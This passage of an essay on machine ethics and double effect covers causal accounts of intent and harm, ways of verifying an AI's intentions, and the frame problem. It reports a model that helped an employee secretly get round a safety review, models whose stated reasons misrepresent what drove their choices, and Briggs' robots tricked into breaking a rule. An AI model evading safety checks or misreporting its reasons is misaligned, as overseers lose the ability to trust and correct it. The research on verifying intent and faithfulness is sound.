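Even the right equations may not be enough to identify causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. With suitable labels, the equations for this case match those for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. Yet most people call the lightning a cause of the fire, but not the antidote a cause of the man's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of how normal each possible situation is. The ranking also explains why, if a patient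 goes untreated in a hospital with 100 doctors, only the doctor assigned to him caused his continued illness. They acknowledge that a modeller could then defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking.

### The alternative act

What the definition counts as intended also depends on its reference set, the alternatives with which an action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could instead have taken no job, or another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is no job, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job, because he would have earned the money anyway.

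They usually favour comparing an act with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, and sometimes with the morally best act as well. In double-effect reasoning, the choice of comparison can make an intended harm no longer count as intended. Suppose the agent on the footbridge could also stop the trolley with an emergency brake that would wreck it, and minds a wrecked trolley twice as much as a death. Braking is worth −2 and pushing the man is worth −1, so the agent pushes him.

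If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the agent intends the hit, as before. If it contains only braking, which is what most people would expect of the agent, fixing the hit gives −3, since the man dies and the brake still wrecks the trolley. Fixing the trolley as undamaged gives 0, so the agent intends only to spare the trolley, and the hit becomes a side effect. If the set contains both alternatives, the agent again intends the hit, but the definition doesn't require including both.

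### The baseline for harm

A double-effect program must also identify which effects are bad, and under causal definitions of harm this depends on a comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. It defines harm as the expected loss of utility, counting only the possibilities in which the person would have been better off under the default.

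Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only the second is harmful compared with no treatment, because half of the patients it kills would otherwise have lived.

The default is sometimes to act. Alice doesn't harm Bob by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, but she does if she is a shop clerk and he has paid for them. The physical facts of the refusal may be the same, but the default has changed from keeping the clubs to handing them over.

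In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that comparing an act with a default action can hide real harm. For example, a doctor might follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the comparison shows no harm. The paper instead uses a default level of utility. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one.

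They also allow some facts to stay fixed during the comparison, which helps with the case of the overloaded boat. In HERA's analysis, throwing the man overboard did not cause his death, since he would have drowned anyway. But if the model has separate variables for the two ways of dying, and the fact that the boat doesn't sink stays fixed, he lives if the crew doesn't throw him overboard, so throwing him harms him.

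The choice of variables and the choice of default can each change whether an act counts as harm. Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the model's only options are this rescue and letting Betty drown, Veronica didn't harm her. When the model also includes a rescue without the fracture, Veronica harmed Betty if the default is that Betty is safe and uninjured, but not if the default is that she drowns. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Beckers and colleagues offer a general method for choosing the default, and Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

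### Oblique intent

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with defendants who describe their aims narrowly. In a standard example, the owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone aboard will die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the case. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value *k*. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 100 + *k*. If the deaths were going to happen anyway, going shopping would be worth only 1 + *k*, and the owner would still prefer to plant the bomb. Under the definition, then, the owner doesn't intend the deaths.

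English law can still treat this as murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*. Ashton's version applies to a side effect of an act by which the agent intends something else. The agent obliquely intends the side effect if, for a chosen threshold C between 0 and 1, either of these holds:

```
P(side effect, given the act)                           >  C
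P(side effect, given the act and the intended outcome)  >  C
```

The second line covers unreliable methods. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner gets the insurance money, so the owner obliquely intends them. Neither line mentions the agent's utilities, so a court would not need to know them in detail.

This makes the choice between the two trolley models much less important. In the footbridge case, the agent intends the man's death directly in the merged model and, because the death is certain, obliquely in the separate one. But if a double-effect program's rule against intending harm also covered oblique intent, the program would forbid throwing the switch too, as the causal certainty test of closeness would. It would then distinguish intended from foreseen harm only when the harm was not certain or nearly certain.

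Ashton doesn't propose using it that way. He says the law still needs double effect, or something like it, to excuse surgeons who knowingly injure patients to save them. His companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also discusses an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result in question, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child. The exception doesn't clearly cover the bystander at the switch, who is trying to prevent five deaths but not the workman's.

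A program could record direct and oblique intent separately and apply the doctrine's ban only to direct intent. It could still rule out the plane owner's act without using oblique intent, because an insurance payment doesn't justify killing the passengers, so the act fails the doctrine's fourth condition. The footbridge case is harder because five lives do outweigh one. The program would have to rely on direct intent, which depends on whether its programmer gave the hit and the death separate variables.

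## Where the intentions in a description come from

Two robots can shove the same man with the same motion, one to clear its path and the other to hurt him. A double-effect program needs the robot's intention to tell these cases apart, and in most of the programs described so far, a person typed it in.

In a scene like the shelf case, "intention" can refer to three things: what the robot intends by its shove, what the man intends, and what a neighbour watching through the window thinks the robot intended. The doctrine's conditions are about the robot's own intentions. The robot needs to know the man's intentions to predict what he will do, since he may be about to catch the shelf himself, and to judge whether he is an innocent bystander, since he may have tipped it over on purpose. The neighbour's opinion may be wrong and has no place in the test, but it can easily get in because human judgments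 are the most readily available data about intention.

### A planner with a stated goal

The robot's own intentions are easiest to find if it uses a STRIPS-style planner, whose goal is already explicit. Suppose the goal is "child safe" and the plan is to shove the man and then catch the shelf. Catching the shelf requires a clear path and the shove provides one, so the clear path is a means. The shove also makes "man injured" true, but no later step requires that, so the injury is a side effect. (As the footbridge showed, this method misses harms that work through events other than the agent's own actions.)

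A neural network that learned from rewards or text contains no such list. It takes in camera images and outputs arm movements, and nothing in between is labelled as a goal.

### What a system has to expose

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a complete black box of this kind against double effect. A white box is the other extreme, a system whose beliefs and intentions a verifier can read at any time. They set a minimum between the two, the *gray box requirement*, under which a verifier must at any moment be able to establish what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do.

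Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that a utility function can't replace the intentions. Most people would value winning a million dollars very highly, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. An intention therefore depends on at least utility and the perceived chance of success. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard how motivation leads to intention as an open question.

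Their other example has two self-driving cars with the same utility function and the same options. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car then has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Double effect permits the ordinary car to hit the dog, but not the car that likes killing dogs.

The example works only if the utility function is a moral score that someone else assigns to the effects. A car that likes killing dogs presumably gives a dead dog a positive value in its own preferences. So the two arguments show that neither an outside score nor preferences without beliefs are enough to determine an agent's intentions. They leave open whether the agent's own preferences, its beliefs about cause and effect, and its available acts would be enough together.

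### Intention as the reason for a choice

Ward and colleagues answer yes in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of whether the agent would still have had a reason for its choice if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. They also use minimal sets, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, to cover agents with several aims.

Their definition also makes intentions depend on circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to go there.

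Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing acts, and let π′ be an alternative policy. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular set of circumstances if the outcome belongs to a set Y, and those circumstances belong to a set W, such that:

```
(1)  expected utility of π  ≤  expected utility of π′ with the
                               outcomes in Y held, in the
                               circumstances W, at the values
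                               that π would have given them
(2)  no smaller Y or W satisfies (1)
```

This distinguishes the two cars. Suppose a human death has utility −10 for both cars, while a dog's death has utility −1 for the ordinary car and +1 for the other. The table gives the utility of hitting the human instead, with different outcomes held fixed.

| Outcome held fixed | Ordinary car | Dog-killing car |
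|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| The human lives | 0 | 0 |
| The dog dies | −11 | −9 |
| Both | −1 | +1 |
| *Hitting the dog, for comparison* | −1 | +1 |

The human's survival is reason enough for the ordinary car to hit the dog, so it doesn't intend the dog's death. For the other car, hitting the human becomes as good as hitting the dog only if the human's survival and the dog's death are both fixed, so it intends both. A verifier with access to each car's utilities and causal model could therefore derive this difference in intention.

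### What changed from the 2018 definition

Ward and colleagues reject a further step in the older definition, which treats the best value a variable could take as the intended outcome. For example, a recommendation algorithm gets utility when a user watches its videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility, but nothing it does makes this more likely. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends only that the user fall asleep with the app running, and not that the user watch the video, even though it chose the video so that the user would watch it.

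The new definition reverses both verdicts. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model, so an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

They also prove a criterion that uses only the model's graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the outcome to something in its utility. Whenever such a path exists, some choice of equations makes the outcome intended, so the graph alone can't rule out any more outcomes.

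Oddly for double effect, this criterion can make it harder to rule out intent when a robot minds causing harm. On the clearing reading of the shelf case, suppose the robot cares only about the child. No arrow leads from the man's injury to the robot's utility, so the graph shows that it doesn't intend the injury. If the robot also minds hurting the man, there is such an arrow, and the verifier needs the numbers as well as the graph to rule out intent. Under the full definition, this robot still doesn't intend the injury, since guaranteeing the injury would give it no reason to hold back from saving the child.

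### Reading intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up a neural network's causal model or utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An observer fixes an outcome in the agent's surroundings and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change to the surroundings would have been enough to cause this, the agent intended the outcome.

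This version agrees with the original definition if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it acts in the best possible way under every intervention, and if it changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't meet this standard. A robot that fails to notice that an outcome is already guaranteed will carry on, so the test will miss its intention. The test can also give a false positive if an altered scene confuses the robot and it changes course. Taken literally, even a thermostat passes the test, because it turns off the heating once the room is warm.

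Ward and colleagues first apply it to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin. Checking every minimal set of outcomes, as the definition strictly requires, wasn't feasible.

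They then tried the test on GPT-4 by adding sentences to prompts:

| Situation | What they added | Change in GPT-4's behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to get help | It intended the user to get help |
| GPT-4 has orders to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended this |
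| The same orders | The user says "apple" | It goes on hinting | It didn't intend "apple" |
| A user wants a French text about making the explosive C-4 translated | The user already knows how to make C-4 | It refuses to translate | It intended the user to learn how |

The last verdict looks absurd. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the added sentence named them. Alternatively, the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence gave GPT-4 information as well as fixing an outcome. Each test was a single conversation, so the results are not rates, and the experimenters had to judge whether two replies differed in meaning.

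A physical simulator might allow cleaner interventions in the care robot case. A verifier could run the shelf scene so that the shelf strikes the man whatever the robot does. A robot that wanted to block the shelf with the man's body would then no longer need to shove him, whereas one that wanted a clear path still would. But someone has to build a simulator in which the verifier can guarantee that the man is struck without disturbing the rest of the scene.

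### How much behaviour can reveal

Recordings of ordinary behaviour are a weaker source than such experiments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees an agent's decisions and their results, and who may assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two internal models the AI could have that fit the observations equally well. If the patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the AI would favour the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, so the observer can't tell which it will choose.

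They derive exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision in such an altered environment. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. An observer can use behaviour to estimate how much harm an agent believes it causes, but only to within a range. Behaviour also can never prove that an agent intends to be unfair, under a standard definition of fairness that compares how a person is treated with how they would have been treated had they belonged to another group. A log of a care robot's past work would therefore be poor evidence of what it intends to do when a shelf tips over for the first time.

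Other recent papers disagree about what intentions there are to find in an agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which acts bring reward without learning to predict what the acts will do. It suggests testing for disappointment using the agent's own estimate of future reward, which would presumably fall if the agent failed to get what it was aiming at. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, and treats what it means for an agent to intend something as "up for negotiation". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system, examining which outcomes are the reason for its architecture. This is useful for understanding the designers, but it doesn't establish why the finished robot shoved someone.

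### Asking a language model for its reasons

A system that can talk could satisfy the gray box requirement by stating its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered this in 2017 and objected that the verifier would have to trust the system to report honestly. Recent experiments suggest that a report can also be wrong for reasons other than dishonesty.

The most favourable evidence comes from models with preferences that experimenters chose at random. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each person gave five features random weights, which never appeared in the training data. The models then reported, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each feature. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50,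 compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before this training. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the trained models' correlations to about 0.75.

That is much better than guessing, but a double-effect check may depend on a single weight. If a robot correctly reports the weights it gives to speed and the child's safety, but reports the wrong sign for the man's injury, the correlation could still be high and the verdict would be wrong.

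Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help someone predict a model's other choices. They took 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics, and gave them to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of the first. They scored the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

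```
(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. But about 5% to 15% were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

One of the misleading explanations came from a trolley-like dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A verifier that copied the stated principle into an encoding would have recorded a respectable reason but left out that the victims' sex had changed the choice.

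*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and looks for its causes by editing the prompt. One model had helped an employee secretly get round a safety review. The cause was an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", and without that line the model always behaved differently.

They also gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of an edit's effects. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. In an analysis of one tool, the output included an explicit statement of the link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts.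 Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, and sometimes produced confident claims that misled the stronger predictors.

The two groups disagree about whether models have inside knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. The tests differ enough that both results could be right.

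What a verifier finds also depends on which part of the output it reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), experimenters planted hints in prompts. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. Two methods of scoring faithfulness gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so any such figure depends partly on the scoring method. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time.

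Even a fully accurate account of what caused a choice might not identify the intention behind it. The instruction to be bold caused the model to help the employee, but the help wasn't meant to bring about boldness. These experiments mostly test which features of a prompt drive a choice, but double-effect reasoning depends on what the choice is meant to achieve. A stated reason is still useful for suggesting which outcome to fix in a behavioural test.

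### Inferring what other people intend

The care robot usually can't run experiments on the man by the shelf, but it can use *inverse planning* to reason backwards from what he does to what he wants. The robot assumes that he chooses acts that serve his desires, given his beliefs. It works out what he would do under each of several possible sets of desires, and gives more weight to the sets that would have led him to act as he did.

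*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) used this method to model how people judge trolley cases. The model represents the agent's decision as a diagram of choices, states of the world and utilities. It finds the best plan and its most favourable likely outcome, then removes parts of the diagram. The agent intends a part if removing it would change the best plan and removing less would not.

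The model applies to whole plans, which matters when the first step looks terrible. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty branch. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which makes sense only if the agent also means to throw the second, so the model infers that the agent intends to save everyone. Similarly, the clearing shove makes sense only together with the catch.

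An observer doesn't know the agent's desires, so the model starts by assuming a small chance that the agent wants to kill people and a somewhat better than even chance that the agent values loved ones more than strangers. It then samples possible desires, computes the plan for each, and keeps the desires whose plans lead to the observed act.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online to read about a man named Hank who threw a switch. The story had 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

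In every version, people were more willing to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. In its permissibility judgments, inferred intention had 80% of the weight and the net number of lives saved had 20%.

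This is a close fit, but only to a narrow set of cases that share one track layout. The participants also read a story that told them who was on each track and what the switch did. A robot would first have to get those facts from its cameras. Beliefs are also hard to infer. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports near-perfect inference of agents' motivations from their behaviour in a simulated navigation task, but less than 50% accuracy for their belief systems. Someone who leans on a shelf without knowing that a child is behind it may move just like someone who does know.

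The man's consent matters too. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that moral evaluation depends on the recipient's mental states as well as the wrongdoer's. If the man shouts "push me under it", the blocking shove is a different act, and the robot can't tell from his posture alone that he is willing.

### When moral views colour the answer

In the wildflower case, readers want to say that the bystander intended the workman's death. Inverse planning could explain this without assuming that their disapproval affects their judgment. Hardly anyone values a flower above a life, so a bystander who turns the trolley to spare a flower may well have wanted the workman dead, and readers may be sensibly inferring this from the strange choice.

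That explanation works less well for Joshua Knobe's best-known example of the *side-effect effect*. The chairman of a company approves a programme to increase profits. He knows that it will harm the environment and says he doesn't care at all. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment and he is just as indifferent, most people say that he didn't help it intentionally. People know his attitude in both versions, so they have much less to infer about what he wants. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends neither effect, since he would approve the programme for the profits alone.

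Moral judgments also depend on intentions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. The blow seems much worse if they raised the hand to hit the person than if they raised it to answer a question. The side-effect effect therefore makes moral judgments partly circular, and it does the same to Delaney's appeal to felt closeness.

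A designer could build this circle into a robot by training it on videos in which people labelled each person's intentions. The robot would learn to predict what the neighbour at the window will say, which might be useful for explaining its actions afterwards. But if it used those labels to fill in the intentions in an encoding, its double-effect program could find a forbidden intention partly because the labellers already thought the act was wrong.

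## The frame problem: finding the effects that matter

Even if the care robot has a clear intention and a sensible set of variables, it still has to work out what its shove would do. The shove would move the man, and it might also spill his pan of hot soup on the child. It wouldn't change the colour of the walls. An encoding needs to include the soup but not the walls, and the robot has to identify what matters without first checking everything a shove might affect. Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they took from an older, narrower question about logic that logicians have largely answered.

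### What an action leaves unchanged

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised the narrow question in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Shanahan explains it with two actions:

```
after Paint(x, c):  Colour(x, c)
after Move(x, p):   Position(x, p)
```

A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but classical logic can derive only that it is in the garden, because nothing in the description rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position.

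Most actions leave most fluents unchanged, so M actions and N fluents require almost M × N frame axioms. If each of 50 actions changes three of 200 fluents, a programmer would write 150 lines about effects and 9,850 about non-effects.

The description would be much shorter if we could assume that an action changes nothing unless the description says otherwise. This default is called the *common sense law of inertia*. Classical logic can't express it, because adding a formula to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. A conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn when someone adds an exception, such as that moving the object into a pot of paint changes its color. Logicians therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses only interpretations with as few exceptions as possible.

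In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a simple use of this idea fails in what became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. The gun should stay loaded during the wait, so the man should die, which is an exception to the rule that living things stay alive. In another interpretation, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. This also contains just one exception, so the logic doesn't favor the first interpretation and can't be used to prove that the man dies. A double-effect program built on this logic could not establish that shooting someone is harmful.

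Raymond Reiter's *successor state axioms* avoid the problem by listing every way in which a fluent can change:

```
Colour(x, c) holds after action a  if and only if
    a is Paint(x, c),  or
    Colour(x, c) held before a, and a does not paint x another colour
```

This takes one axiom per fluent, or 200 in the example above. The gun stays loaded during the wait because waiting isn't on the list of actions that unload it. The event calculus gets the same result by assuming that the listed events and effects are the only ones, then applying persistence. Shanahan judges the narrow problem "more-or-less solved", although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change.

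Both methods assume that the list of effects is complete, so an ethical check treats any unlisted effect as one that won't happen. If nobody wrote down that a shove can spill soup, the program infers that the soup stays in the pan.

### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

The *ramification problem* is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves too. The encoding needs a causal rule that moving a container moves its contents. A rule that anything in a cup is where the cup is would not be enough, because it would also be satisfied if the spoon stayed behind and was no longer in the cup.

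The *qualification problem* concerns preconditions that nobody listed. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or, in McCarthy's example, there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. No list of such exceptions is complete, so a program normally assumes that an action works unless it has evidence to the contrary.

A double-effect check depends most on ramifications. Whoever writes the encoding is unlikely to forget the effect the agent wants, since it is the reason for the action, but can easily forget side effects because they play no part in the plan. Leaving out a harm makes an act look better under the doctrine's fourth condition, which weighs harm against benefit. Leaving out a link between a harm and the benefit can make a means look like a side effect.

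The benefit can depend on preconditions that the action description doesn't list. If the robot can't hold the weight of the shelf, shoving the man out of the way injures him and the shelf still hits the child. The intention was good and the injury was not a means, but there was no benefit to justify the injury.

The law of inertia also depends on the choice of fluents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Logic can represent this in one line, as Shanahan points out, but we can't use it to explain why "fridgeon" is a bad fluent and "injured" a good one. A program that adds up values could go wrong with a more ordinary bad fluent, such as "lives near an injured person",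 and count one broken wrist as a harm to everyone on the street.

### Dennett, Fodor and relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the broad problem with a story about three robots in his essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb destroys it.

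R1's designers build R1D1, which considers the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 deduces that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. Its bomb goes off too, while it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

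R1 has the ramification problem, and a rule that objects on a wagon move with it would have saved it. The later robots have the right rules but fail to find the few that matter in time. Checking each rule for relevance can itself take too long.

Programmers can reduce the computation with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates the facts that its action directly concerns and leaves the rest alone. This is fast, but the robot with the cup would never check for a spoon. Fodor asked how a robot could know that it had checked enough, which he compared to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

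Which effects of an action are relevant depends on the robot's task. After the robot takes a cup off a shelf, it matters that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that to consider only what is relevant in its present context, a robot would first need to recognise that context, which would require picking out the relevant features, which would in turn require a wider context, and so on without end.

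McDermott replied that people also miss consequences, as beginners at chess do, so a robot needs only to be good enough. Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts but wanted to know how they choose where to stop looking. His concern was how to recognise what is relevant, not just how long it takes to search a large memory. Shanahan notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But somebody first has to realise that both are relevant to the question.

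Shanahan treats this broader problem as unsolved for systems that reason with sentence-like representations. He reports several proposals for avoiding it, including robots that respond directly to their surroundings without such representations. Dreyfus thought the early robots only sidestepped the problem, because they reacted to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. Shanahan and Bernard Baars propose a system in which many specialist processes work in parallel and compete to contribute to a shared workspace, so that no central process has to decide what is relevant.

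Double effect narrows the search a little, since only effects with moral value count. A robot could start with the people in the room and check how each might be harmed. But the shove could cause that harm through anything in the room, including a pan of soup.

### Briggs and the tower of cans

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, applied Dennett's argument to robot ethics. He complained that researchers had been building ethical reasoners that take as given such things as whether a soldier is surrendering. A robot would have to work these out from its sensors, and if it got them wrong, even a perfect ethical reasoner would give the wrong verdict.

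To isolate this difficulty, he imagined a robot, M1, whose only moral rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. M1 is in a room with several coloured towers and knows who owns each. The red one belongs to someone who is absent. If the operator orders M1 to knock it down, M1 refuses.

M1 also obeys simple commands to go straight, go backwards, turn left and turn right. The operator uses these to line it up with the red tower, then commands it to go straight, and M1 crashes into the cans. The rule was about knocking down towers, but M1 had no information that driving forwards can knock one down.

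A programmer can add the missing inference, but other cases will require more. The red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple onto it. If M1 can also throw things, move towers or repaint them, there are many more ways to get round the rule. Even if the programmer anticipated them all, M1 would end up like R1D1, working through every trick its operator might try. Briggs gives the example of a military robot that considers millions of possible misuses while an enemy attacks.

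He discusses two of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ideas that might help. One lets a human override the ethical system after entering credentials, which leaves a record of who did it. The other is a "guilt" counter that makes the robot more cautious after it learns that it has acted wrongly. Neither finds the relevant effects, though the counter can change the robot's behavior after it has missed one.

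Briggs next supposes that the programmer has fixed the movement commands, and that the robot accepts whatever its operator says as true. He calls this version GI-1, for "gullible idiot". The operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is faulty and that the tower in front of it is really green, so GI-1 knocks the red tower down. The next version, GI-2, relies on its sensors when they conflict with what the operator says. The operator instead tells it that the tower's owner has just given him the tower. GI-2's sensors cannot contradict this claim, so it knocks the tower down too.

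The last version stops accepting what the operator tells it after one unethical order. It can't be tricked this way, but members of the public find it unusable. If someone forgets which tower is whose and gives an unethical order by accident, they can't explain the mistake, because the robot no longer accepts what they say.

Briggs suggests that the robot should ask questions to find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that the command will destroy the protected tower, and whether he still wants the robot to carry it out. If he tells the robot to go straight, it could point out that this would knock over the red tower, and an honest operator would apologise. Briggs admits that a robot can't easily judge whether someone is trustworthy from what that person says.

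The movement commands and the lies expose different weaknesses. M1 lacked an inference about an indirect effect, which is the frame problem in its ordinary sense. GI-2 had all the inferences it needed but relied on a false premise. A double-effect reasoner would face both problems. It could fail to infer that extending the arm would push the man, and it could accept a bystander's false claim that the man had agreed to be pushed.

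### Moral relevance and moral rules

If nobody can write rules for what is relevant, perhaps nobody can write complete rules for what is right. This is roughly the argument of Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?*. It can be set out in steps:

1. Many cognitive scientists treat thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules of the kind found in computer programs.
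2. This approach has persistently failed to explain how people find what is relevant.
3. People therefore probably don't find it by following such rules.
4. Moral judgment also requires finding what is relevant.
5. So exceptionless general principles probably can't capture all of morality, and people don't need such principles to become competent moral judges.

The conclusion is close to *moral particularism*, the view that whether an act is right depends on its particular combination of features and not on general principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists hold that principles commonly have exceptions and that those exceptions often have their own.

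The fifth step is the weakest, because how people recognise right acts is a different question from what makes those acts right. A true principle with no exceptions might exist even if nobody consults it, just as people catch balls without solving equations of motion. The steps support the claim about moral competence much better than the claim about morality itself.

W. D. Ross took a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he held that some features, such as being an act of gratitude, always count in an act's favour, but he saw no use in exceptionless principles about what to do once every consideration has been taken into account. On this view, a general rule can identify a consideration and still leave the final decision to judgment. Double effect already has a similar structure, because its fourth condition requires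 the good to be weighty enough but includes no formula for weighing it.

Another reply is that a moral procedure can include a step for revising itself. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Principled Ethics* sketches a procedure that the agent restarts after noticing a new feature of the situation. This may describe how careful people think, but it would not have helped R1, whose difficulty was noticing the relevant feature in the first place.

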